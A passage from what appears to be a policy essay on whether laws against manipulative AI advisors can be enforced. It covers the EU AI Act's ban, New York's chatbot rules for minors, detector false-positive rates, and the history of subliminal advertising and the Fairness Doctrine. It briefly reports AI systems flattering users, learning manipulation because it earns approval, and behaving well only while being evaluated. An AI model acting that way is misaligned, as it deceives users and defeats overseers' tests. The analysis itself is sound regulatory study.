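| A companion app makes users feel guilty for leaving | Yes | Probably | Yes, if it affects how long they stay |
| The one-sided reply about pork | No | Yes, if a balanced reply would have led her elsewhere | Only if many users get similar replies |
| The prosecutor's investigation | No | Yes | Yes, if someone later learns who was guilty |
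| A year of advice chosen to change someone's values | No | Yes, but it would take a year | Yes, if it moves many users the same way |
| A bias that all leading models share | No | Only if the fair conditions exclude AI | Only with a comparison group that doesn't use AI |

For a very persuasive AI, statistical tests look the most promising because they measure what happens to people rather than relying on anyone's opinion of the argument. They can also detect a long plan in which every message is harmless. Their main weakness is that averaging can hide effects on small groups. If an advisor changed the minds of a fifth of the people in a vulnerable group that made up 2 percent of its users, the overall share would move by only 0.4 percentage points, too little for an audit of 10,000 people in each group to detect reliably. The auditor would have to guess which small groups to check separately.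 Even a clear result would apply only to the group, so the woman could learn that her advisor had been turning people against pigs without knowing whether it had turned her.

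## Whether a legal ban on manipulation can be enforced

The European Union has banned manipulative AI but has not settled what counts as manipulation. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has made it illegal to sell, deploy or use an AI system that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products, enforce the ban. They can open investigations on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

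The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the EU's executive interprets the article. Its interpretation isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission deliberately kept it narrow because, it says, breaking these bans interferes most with other people's freedom and brings the Act's highest fines.

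### Five conditions

An authority has to show that five conditions hold together, with a plausible causal link from the technique to the harm.

The ban applies only if the AI uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, and the Act defines none of these. The Commission calls a technique subliminal if people are unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions or on how they form values and opinions. It says a technique can be "purposefully manipulative" even if nobody intends the manipulation. A system can learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation earns better ratings, as happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. A company can avoid the ban if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. Chatbots that make false statements by mistake usually don't count as deceptive.

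The technique must have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, so good intentions are no defence. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that pushes some users to exercise without rest or water, which could give them a heart attack.

*Impaired ability to decide.* The distortion must appreciably reduce people's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission mentions forming opinions and beliefs in this context. It also borrows from EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. That might cover the one-sided reply about pork.

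For the ban to apply, the technique must lead people to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The authority normally asks whether the technique is likely to affect an average member of the group, but it can consider the effect on a particular person when the manipulation is personalised.

The decision must cause significant harm to a person or group, or be reasonably likely to. The Commission includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are, and it accepts that harm can build up over time.

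Ordinary persuasion stays legal. According to the Commission, persuaders are open about their aims, give accurate information, and leave people able to judge for themselves, though they may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Advertising isn't manipulative in itself. Even a subliminal technique can be acceptable if people consent to it, as in a language-learning app that openly uses one.

A more surprising example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover it because the discomfort of quitting isn't significant harm. On this reading, the article mostly leaves companies free to manipulate people when the manipulation is for those people's own good, which followers of Kant would object to.

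### A changed value and no victim

The article works better against something like fraud, such as a chatbot that imitates the voice of the woman's brother to sell her a fake investment, than against an advisor that soothes her doubts about meat for two years.

| Condition | The fake brother | The soothing advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Yes, it deceives her | Probably, if it learned to soothe her because that earned approval |
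| Objective or effect | Yes | Doubtful, since she shops as she always did |
| Impaired ability to decide | Yes, she doesn't know who is advising her | Arguably, if it kept relevant facts from her |
| A different decision | Yes, she transfers the money | Only if she would otherwise have given up meat |
| Significant harm | Yes, she loses her savings | None to any person |

The case against the advisor fails most clearly on harm. The woman it manipulated isn't ill, poor or distressed, and harm to the pigs doesn't count because the article covers only harm to persons. The case would fail for the same reason if the advisor had manipulated her into becoming a healthy vegetarian.

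A change in someone's moral outlook can eventually lead to harm. Suppose a chatbot spends three years teaching a man to despise immigrants, and in the fourth he attacks one. The delay doesn't rule out a case, because the Commission says the timing of harm doesn't matter as long as the harm is reasonably likely. But to intervene in the second year, an authority would have to show that an attack was likely. Its only evidence would be that the man had become more hostile to immigrants, and most people with such views never attack anyone.

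Causation is hard to prove even after a death. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, discusses a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow blamed the chatbot, but he was already in despair, and the company had nothing to gain from losing a user. Nobody brought a criminal or negligence case, which Krook thinks may mean the evidence was too weak. Krook compares this with the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old. A coroner found that material she had seen online, some of it selected by algorithms without her asking, had contributed to her death. So an official can trace harm to the combined effect of many small influences. But coroners don't decide who is legally liable, and this one had a death to work back from, whereas an investigator in the woman's case would have only an opinion about pigs to work from.

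### What the critics would change

An early draft of the Act, leaked in April 2021, came closer to protecting values. According to *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025), it would have banned AI that used interface design to make people "form an opinion or take a decision to their detriment". The Commission left this ban out of the proposal it published a week later. Boine thinks the Commission probably wanted to keep nudging legal and believed that people reason freely unless something they can't perceive influences them.

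Several critics wrote while lawmakers were still debating that proposal to ban subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the proposal covered hidden content, such as an image flashed too briefly to notice, when the real danger is hidden intent. If a tobacco company pays influencers to include cigarettes in their posts, teenagers see the cigarettes but not the reason they are there. Cohen also objected to protecting only certain groups, such as children, because machine learning can find weaknesses specific to one person.

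The final text partly addresses Cohen's point by adding purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. The Commission also says that although loneliness doesn't put someone in a protected group, exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). An advisor that used the woman's loneliness to put her off meat could therefore meet the first condition.

Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, proposed a wider reading of the existing words instead of new ones. In the narrow scientific sense, a subliminal stimulus is one that people don't notice, and the effects of such stimuli are weak and very brief. Bermúdez and colleagues would also include any technique likely to leave people unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. They give the example of Uber telling drivers who were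 about to stop work that they were a few dollars short of an arbitrary target. The drivers could read the message perfectly well, but might not have realised why it kept them driving. The Commission's guidelines contain nearly the same definition. (Huawei, which has an interest in how strict the law is, funded the paper.)

*The AI Act Manipulation Gap* (Boine, 2025, Emory International Law Review) argues that even the final ban covers too little, and proposes defining manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". This definition fits the advisor that exploits the woman's loneliness, since that advisor turns her need for friends against her. It less clearly fits the soothing advisor, which gave her the comfort she wanted, and by the end she would deny that anyone had acted against her.

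None of these definitions helps much while the law requires significant harm. Bermúdez and colleagues even cite that requirement as a reason their wide definition wouldn't overburden companies. Other critics would change the requirement. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, consider harm to people's time and to their right to an un-manipulated opinion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) would extend the ban to cover manipulated preferences as well as manipulated behaviour. Leiser, whose proposals appear in The Regulatory Review's *Protecting Consumers from the Dark*, wants the Act to cover tactics that alter preferences gradually and may do no immediate, tangible harm.

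These changes would bring the woman's case within the law, but they would also remove the harm condition, which keeps officials out of most disputes about opinions. An authority could then fine a company for changing minds about abortion if the authority disapproved of the technique, and the techniques are the hardest part of the article to define. It would be safer to drop the condition only for techniques that an inspector can recognise without taking a view on the subject, such as hiding a sponsor.

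### New York's list

Similarly, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on October 28, 2026, that lists features a chatbot may not have when it talks with anyone under 18. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*.

The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists specific things a chatbot may not do when talking with a child, without using the word "manipulation". The chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, imply a personal relationship with the child, flatter the child, or present anything as its own opinion. It also may not encourage the child to keep their conversations secret, or use personal matters that the child mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours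 ago.

An inspector can check for most of these features by reading transcripts, without having to work out whether the chatbot bypassed a child's judgment, what the child would otherwise have decided, or whether the child came to harm. Flattery is harder to judge, because the bill doesn't define it. If a chatbot calls a pupil's essay excellent, the inspector may have to assess the essay to decide whether the praise is flattery.

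The memory rule could protect a child's values better than the EU's article does. A chatbot that can't use what a girl said last week about her loneliness could not easily carry out a long plan to change her. But the list would still allow a year of one-sided replies like the one about pork.

Adults have to prove their age because a company can't see who is typing to its chatbot. The bill bars a company from offering the listed features to any user until it has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor, and ticking a box doesn't count. Until the state's detailed rules are in force, a company may take a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are 18 or over. The company must offer more than one method, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the data afterwards.

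So the woman would have to prove her age before her advisor could remember her worries about pigs from one day to the next. A man who is privately losing his faith may be reluctant to prove his age, even if the law protects his data. A company could avoid the checks by removing the listed features for everyone. That would spare adults the flattery, but they would also lose much of the memory that makes an advisor useful.

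The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. This seems exaggerated for the later version, which still lets companies offer children chatbots that lack the listed features. But the exemption for research and technical assistants applies only if they can't respond on other subjects, so a general chatbot that helps with homework doesn't qualify.

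### Eleven million flags

Inspectors can't read every transcript, so they would need software to pick out the suspicious ones. Suppose people have a billion conversations with AI, and one in a thousand is manipulative. A detector that catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag about 11 million conversations, about 10 million of them wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
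|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Not manipulative | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Total | 10,980,000 | 989,020,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The detector flags about 11 million conversations, and only 9 percent of them are manipulative. It flags nearly all the manipulative conversations and only 1 percent of the honest ones, but honest conversations are so much more common that they make up most of the flags. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would take 915,000 hours, or more than 500 people working full time for a year. For even half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest conversation in a thousand.

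A second, equally accurate detector could recheck the flagged conversations. If the two detectors' errors were independent, about 91 percent of the conversations that both flagged would be manipulative. But two models trained on similar text would probably make many of the same errors.

The invented figures are also optimistic. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the model agreed with a human rater much less often than these figures imply. A detector that reads one conversation at a time also cannot find manipulation spread across a hundred conversations that are each harmless on their own.

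How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged conversation. A company that blocked every flagged conversation would interrupt ten honest ones for each manipulative one. An inspector building a case against a company can tolerate far more mistakes. She would find about 90 manipulative conversations among 1,000 flagged ones, compared with about one among 1,000 picked at random, and 90 could easily be enough evidence for a fine.

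The detector would be less useful for telling whether manipulation was increasing. If manipulation doubled, the share of flagged conversations would rise from about 1.1 to 1.2 percent. The share would rise by almost the same amount if manipulation stayed constant but the detector began wrongly flagging 1.1 percent of honest conversations instead of 1 percent.

### Records, tests and the burden of proof

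An authority could inspect a company's models instead of its conversations with users. There are far fewer models, so the authority could examine each one carefully and would make fewer false accusations. If it audited the training records of 20 models a year and wrongly accused one honest developer in a hundred, it would make about one false accusation every five years. These audits could catch a company that had deliberately rewarded a model for changing users' beliefs, but they would probably miss an accident like the OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

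Testing a model on volunteers before release could reveal unintended effects. But a one-month test can't show how an AI advisor affects people over two years, and a model might behave better during testing. The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include an AI that recognises an evaluation, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards.

Tests would therefore have to continue after release. *Cognitive Freedom and Legal Accountability* (2025) proposes real-time audits together with ethical assessments. If the audits examined single conversations, they would produce many false alarms, as the detector would. They would work better if they compared large groups of users.

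Whichever method it chose, an authority would depend on evidence the company holds. The EU's rules ease this problem a little, because the authority has to show only that harm is reasonably likely, and a company that took no precautions is in a weaker position. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that companies can cite their compliance with other EU laws, such as data protection law, to help show that they comply with this one.

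Lawmakers could go further and require developers to show that their advisors don't manipulate users, much as drug manufacturers must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. No developer could prove that its advisor never manipulates anyone, but it could run a six-month trial and show that users' values changed no more than a comparison group's, or explain why they did. However, an honest advisor that told people how farmed pigs live would probably change users' values more than that, so its developer would have to rely on the explanation. Many companies would find it cheaper to build advisors that avoid moral questions or repeat what most people already think. Large companies could also afford such trials more easily than small ones.

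A compromise would shift the burden of proof only after the authority had found suspicious evidence, such as a survey showing that people became more accepting of meat only if a meat company sponsored their advisor. The developer would then have to open its records and show that something else had caused the change. The authority would need only evidence that it could gather from outside, and an advisor that changed minds by informing people would be less likely to come under suspicion. But under Article 5(1)(a), the authority couldn't fine the company unless the change was likely to cause someone significant harm. Otherwise, it would need a separate rule, such as one against sponsors secretly paying to influence an advisor's answers.

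## What the subliminal advertising scare and broadcast fairness rules show

The EU's ban on manipulative AI mentions "subliminal" techniques, which an American market researcher, James Vicary, made notorious. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* recounts that on 12 September 1957 Vicary called a press conference about an experiment in a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. He said that for six weeks he had flashed slogans onto the screen during the film *Picnic*, telling people to eat popcorn and drink Coca-Cola. The slogans appeared every five seconds, too briefly for anyone to read. Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* reports his claim that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5 percent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 percent.

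### From popcorn to a toy called Husker-Du

Within months, 41 percent of Americans in one survey had heard of subliminal advertising. Psychologists and advertisers asked Vicary to publish his study, but he never did (Vokey, in *Subliminal Messages*). When Vicary demonstrated his machine, it often broke down, and when it worked, nobody in the audience felt any urge to obey the messages. An independent company tested the machine properly and found no increase in sales.

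In January 1958 Vicary's firm gave a demonstration for members of Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters. Its representatives said the technique couldn't turn a Republican into a Democrat but could get people out to vote, according to Schiller, in *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law review note from the early 1980s. (Schiller believed far too much about subliminal influence, but the note is useful on the legal history.)

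The same year, Canada's public broadcaster flashed "Call now" 352 times during a popular Sunday programme, but nobody called. When it asked viewers to guess the message, about 500 wrote in and none guessed correctly. Almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had read about the popcorn. People can evidently report an influence that wasn't there, so surveys asking users whether an AI has manipulated them need careful interpretation.

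Vicary admitted in 1962 that he had done only the research he needed for a patent application, and that the amount of data he had was "too small to be meaningful."

By then Australia had banned the technique, and the American broadcasters' association had forbidden its members to use it. In Britain, a commercial television company flashed the words "keep watching" in October 1958. The minister responsible told Parliament that subliminal advertising would already break the Television Act of 1954 (Hansard, 1958). The Act required advertisements to be clearly distinguishable from programmes, and an advertisement that viewers could not see was unlikely to meet that requirement. In a letter reproduced in The National Archives' *Subliminal advertising*, another minister was less sure that the Act covered a message that advertised nothing, and suggested asking the government's lawyers. The company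 said viewers could see the words plainly, but it stopped showing them.

The FCC regarded subliminal broadcasts as contrary to the public interest but made no formal rule against them. At Christmas 1973, viewers complained about a television advertisement for the toy Husker-Du that contained the hidden words "Get it". The toy's seller blamed an overenthusiastic young man at the production house. In January 1974 the FCC issued a public notice warning stations that subliminal broadcasts were inconsistent with their obligations. The FCC said such broadcasts were meant to deceive, whether or not they worked. Federal rules still listed the notice in 2025, under the heading *Subliminal perception* (FCC, 1979).

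The FCC's reasoning weakens the usual conclusion that regulators were foolish to ban something useless. People who want a right not to be manipulated could reasonably say that a company wrongs its customers by trying to bypass their judgment, even if it fails. A ban on those grounds doesn't need evidence of an effect. But lawmakers who want to protect people's values, as well as condemn bad intentions, need to know what changes those values.

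### What hidden words can do

Vokey distinguishes two thresholds of awareness. Below the subjective threshold, people feel they are only guessing what they saw, but may guess better than chance. Below the objective threshold, they can't tell whether anything was there. The research Vokey reviews found no good evidence that anything below the objective threshold affects people. Vicary's flashes lasted a third of a millisecond, which put them well below it. Slightly longer flashes have produced more interesting results.

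Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, pooled 23 results from nine articles and found an average correlation of 0.0585 between hidden messages and people's choices. If half the participants in an experiment chose the advertised brand, a correlation of that size would mean that about 53 percent of those who received the hidden message chose it, compared with 47 percent of the others. Trappey considers this effect very small, although a soft drink company would value a gain of that size. But the results differed even in direction. In the largest study, the hidden material seemed to help the advertisements for two products and hurt those for two others.

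Ten years later, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, revived the question by flashing the name of a drink before people chose one. Only thirsty people chose that drink more often. Bermeitinger and colleagues extended the finding to products for tired people, where the effect again depended on whether people were tired. Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Who does Red Bull give wings to*, found that a hidden "Red Bull" slightly raised preference for the drink on average, but had no effect on people who seldom seek thrills.

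The effect also seems to be short-lived and hard to reproduce. In *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, Smarandescu and Shimp (2015) found it in thirsty people in a simulated shop, but it vanished when participants waited 15 minutes before choosing. *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice*, a more recent replication attempt by Huestegge, found hints of an effect among 230 people, but none in a second experiment with 146 people who were made as thirsty as possible.

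Psychologists also still disagree about priming in general, the use of words or images to influence what people do next without their noticing the connection. *From Primed Concepts to Action* pooled 133 studies and found a small average effect on behaviour. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) argues that the average in a similar analysis isn't enough, because the results vary so much that a new study could easily find an effect in the opposite direction.

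A simple warning may be enough to protect people from hidden brand names. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, people who had been warned resisted them, though the link between the warning and the choice was obvious. But warnings did not protect people using biased AI writing assistants, even though the suggestions were visible.

### An easy thing to ban

Subliminal advertising was easy to ban because it had a memorable name, a simple description and almost no defenders. A British MP told Parliament in 1958 that the advertisers' own institute had declared it professionally unacceptable (Hansard). Advertisers lost nothing by giving it up. Spending on ordinary television advertising in Britain rose from £15 million in 1956 to £50 million in 1958 (Hansard). Nobody can show that lawmakers would have been stricter about ordinary advertising if Vicary had not publicized his claims. But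 the scare encouraged people to look for manipulation in hidden messages when most of the money was going into advertisements they could see.

Personalised persuasion may be AI's equivalent of subliminal advertising. Many people find it sinister that a machine might tailor an argument to their weaknesses, and a law against it would be popular. But in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation mattered much less than supplying facts. A ban on only personalised arguments could leave most of the measured effect untouched, though lawmakers might still have other reasons for one, such as privacy.

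American judges soon used the word "subliminal" for things that people could see and hear. In 1968 a federal appeals court wrote of the "subliminal impact" of cigarette commercials, whose jingles nearly everyone knew. Schiller also cites a 1973 California case in which the state's highest court held that a drug company had used "direct and subliminal advertising" to calm doctors' fears about a dangerous drug. In both cases the judges meant that advertising can affect people who aren't paying attention to it, not that it contained secret flashes.

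A 1989 European directive on television prohibited "subliminal" techniques in advertising, later media rules repeated the prohibition, and the AI Act extended it to AI systems. Britain's Communications Act of 2003 instead describes the idea without using the word, barring broadcasters from techniques that influence people's minds without their being "aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred". That could cover much more than briefly flashed messages, since few people are fully aware of why any advertisement works on them. The narrow meaning is easier to enforce, but it covers techniques that barely work. Because the broad meaning also covers ordinary persuasion that does work, a regulator would have to decide which persuasion to allow.

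### Two duties and a letter of complaint

The FCC's Fairness Doctrine dealt with influence that was one-sided but, unlike subliminal messages, not hidden. It began with a 1949 report that required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to present contrasting views on them. *Fairness Doctrine, 1971-1974*, a collection of documents from the period, calls this a "dual obligation". Stations didn't have to give each side equal time, and they could present an opposing view in a separate programme. They normally chose the issues, speakers and format themselves.

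The FCC relied mainly on complaints to enforce its fairness rules. Someone who thought a station had been unfair usually wrote to the station first. If the answer didn't satisfy them, they could write to the FCC. They had to give the date of the broadcast and the issue, and explain why they believed the station's programmes as a whole had neglected the other side. This was hard to show, because few people listen to one station all day. If the complaint looked strong enough, the FCC asked the station to respond, and it could order the station to give the other side airtime. A record of unfairness could also count against a station when it renewed its licence, which it had to do every few years.

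The best-known licence case involved WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. Civil rights campaigners accused it of excluding Black people and supporters of integration from its programmes. When a Black candidate tried to buy airtime, the manager told him his body might end up in the local river if he persisted, according to *Agencies of Regulation* (1978). The FCC renewed the licence anyway, and the campaigners' right to complain helped only because a federal appeals court eventually overruled the FCC and ordered it to refuse renewal.

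The doctrine had its clearest effect on persuasion in a dispute over cigarettes. In December 1966 a young lawyer, John Banzhaf, asked a New York station for time to answer its cigarette commercials, then complained to the FCC. In June 1967 the FCC agreed that stations running such commercials must also broadcast the case against smoking (the letter is reprinted in Kahn's *Documents of American Broadcasting*). Stations then gave health groups a lot of free airtime, though less than the tobacco companies bought. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by roughly 7 percent between 1967 and 1970. Congress banned cigarette commercials from January 1971, so stations no longer had to broadcast the replies, and consumption rose slightly over the next few years. Tobacco companies had offered to withdraw the commercials, which suggests that they minded the replies more than the ban. Other things also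 affected smoking, but the episode is a good argument for answering persuasion instead of banning it.

### Red Lion and Tornillo

A station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, challenged the doctrine in court. In 1964 it had broadcast an attack by a conservative preacher, Billy James Hargis, on the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a book criticizing the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FCC in *Red Lion* (1969).

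The Court based its argument on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same area without interfering with each other, and far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies. The government therefore had to choose who could speak on the air, and it could ask license holders to share that privilege. The Court put listeners' right to hear different views above the broadcaster's right to exclude them. Broadcasters warned that stations would avoid controversy if they had to give critics free time. The justices thought this speculative, but accepted that they would need to reconsider if the doctrine reduced coverage.

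Five years later, the Court unanimously rejected a similar rule for newspapers. The *Miami Herald* had criticised Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida legislature, and he used an old state law to demand space for a reply. His lawyers pointed out that most cities had only one newspaper left and that starting another was very expensive. The Court took the problem seriously, but held that the government still couldn't tell editors what to print. It also thought that an editor facing such a rule might avoid controversy, a concern that had not persuaded it in *Red Lion*, which the opinion didn't mention.

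### Did stations avoid controversy?

The two duties gave stations an incentive to ignore the issues they were supposed to cover. A station that broadcast a programme on strip mining might owe the mining companies or their critics a reply, and might have to pay a lawyer if somebody complained. It could usually avoid both by ignoring the subject, because the FCC very rarely enforced the duty to cover important issues. The FCC did not find a station in breach of that duty until 1976, when it ruled against a radio station in the coalfields of West Virginia that had failed to cover a strip-mining bill.

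In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects. It relied on dozens of accounts from broadcasters, who said they had cancelled programmes or turned down advertisements for fear of complaints. It also argued that scarcity mattered less now that there were many more stations. Most broadcasters wanted the rule gone, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, and the FCC's leaders wanted it gone too. But stations did have an incentive to avoid controversy. They rarely lost fairness cases, as the doctrine's defenders pointed out, but even winning one could be expensive for a small station.

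Bill Ruder, a former official in the Kennedy administration, told the journalist Fred Friendly that Democrats had used complaints to harass right-wing broadcasters in the 1960s, hoping to make it too expensive for them to continue. Friendly linked Cook's complaint to this campaign. In 1969 an aide to President Nixon proposed using the FCC to monitor the television networks, which the White House considered hostile. Any official with power over balance in AI answers would face similar pressure from both parties. Henry Geller, the FCC's general counsel from 1964 to 1970, accepted that judging a station's overall programming could involve very difficult borderline cases and raise First Amendment problems.

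The FCC stopped enforcing the fairness doctrine in 1987, after President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written it into law. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found that the share of AM stations with news, talk and similar formats rose from about 7 percent that year to about 28 percent in 1995. This fits the theory that the doctrine had held such programmes back, but AM stations had other reasons to change. Music listeners were moving to FM, which sounded better, and satellites made it cheap to share a national talk show among hundreds of stations. Counting formats also can't show whether listeners heard more than one side, because a city could gain three talk stations that all agreed.

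Defenders can also cite Britain, where Parliament's *Television Act 1964* required "due impartiality" on political and industrial controversies and barred commercial television companies from broadcasting their own opinions on them. Impartiality could be judged across a series, so each programme didn't have to include every view. British broadcasters still have a similar duty, and they still cover politics. One reason may be that the Act also required enough time for news, so a company couldn't meet the impartiality rule by avoiding political coverage. Britain also had a strong public broadcaster and no First Amendment for stations to invoke against the rule.

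### Balance in a private conversation

Unlike the effect of Vicary's slogans, AI persuasion has been measured repeatedly. Lawmakers can reasonably act on short-term political persuasion now, for instance by regulating campaign chatbots. They know much less about how years with the same AI advisor affect people's values. A few weeks of testing would have exposed Vicary, but a company might replace an AI advisor before a year-long trial of it ended. It would be sensible to start such trials before passing a broad ban, and meanwhile to pass rules that are useful even if the effect turns out to be small, such as requiring sponsors to identify themselves.

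The scarcity argument doesn't fit chatbots well. A few companies provide most of the answers, but there is no physical limit on the number of chatbots, and anyone can download an open model. The chatbot market looks more like the newspaper market in 1974, which had high costs and few large owners, and the Supreme Court still ruled against Tornillo. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court relied on his case when it said that government may not interfere with social media companies' speech to get a better balance of views. An American fairness doctrine for AI would therefore probably fail in court if chatbot answers count as speech. Other countries have more freedom to try one.

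They would still have trouble enforcing it. Everyone who tuned in to a station heard the same programme, so a campaigner could record it and send the tape to the FCC. Nobody else sees the conversations that the woman thinking about meat has with her advisor, and her neighbour's advisor may give quite different answers. She does have one advantage over a radio listener, because she can keep a complete record of what her advisor has told her. If it has given her the campaigners' case forty times and the farmers' case once, she can prove it. But she would first have to suspect bias, and even then she may not want to show a regulator conversations that also mention her marriage.

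Some duties are easier to check than others.

| Duty | Checking a broadcaster | Checking an AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Contain no hidden messages | Slow down the tape | Inspect instructions and training records, which may reveal little |
| Present contrasting views | Listen to its programmes | Ask test questions, though answers to real users may differ |
| Discuss controversial issues | Read the schedule | Count refusals on a list of questions |
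| Identify sponsors | Compare advertisements with contracts | Compare labels with contracts |

A balance rule for chatbots would also tempt companies to avoid controversy, perhaps more than the broadcast rules tempted stations. A station had to fill its schedule with something, while a chatbot can decline to discuss a subject and its company would lose few customers. Any country that wanted balanced answers should therefore test for refusals too, much as British law required broadcasters to carry news as well as be impartial. Inspectors could ask each chatbot a few hundred contested questions every month, from several kinds of account, and publish how often it refused.

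They would also need a rule for what counts as controversial. Under the Fairness Doctrine, an issue usually had to be in dispute before a station owed airtime to opposing views. Stations could show people cooking sausages for decades without giving airtime to a vegetarian. An AI advisor that had learned from its training text to treat eating meat as normal could pass a similar test, because hardly anyone would consider its recipes controversial.

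The cigarette ruling avoided part of this problem by tying the duty to something easy to observe. A station that broadcast a paid commercial for a harmful product had to make time for the other side. A rule that sponsored AI advisors must show an unsponsored answer beside their own would work the same way. Inspectors could check compliance with only the contract and a few test questions. The rule would not address bias that nobody had paid for, and a company could avoid it by refusing sponsorship.
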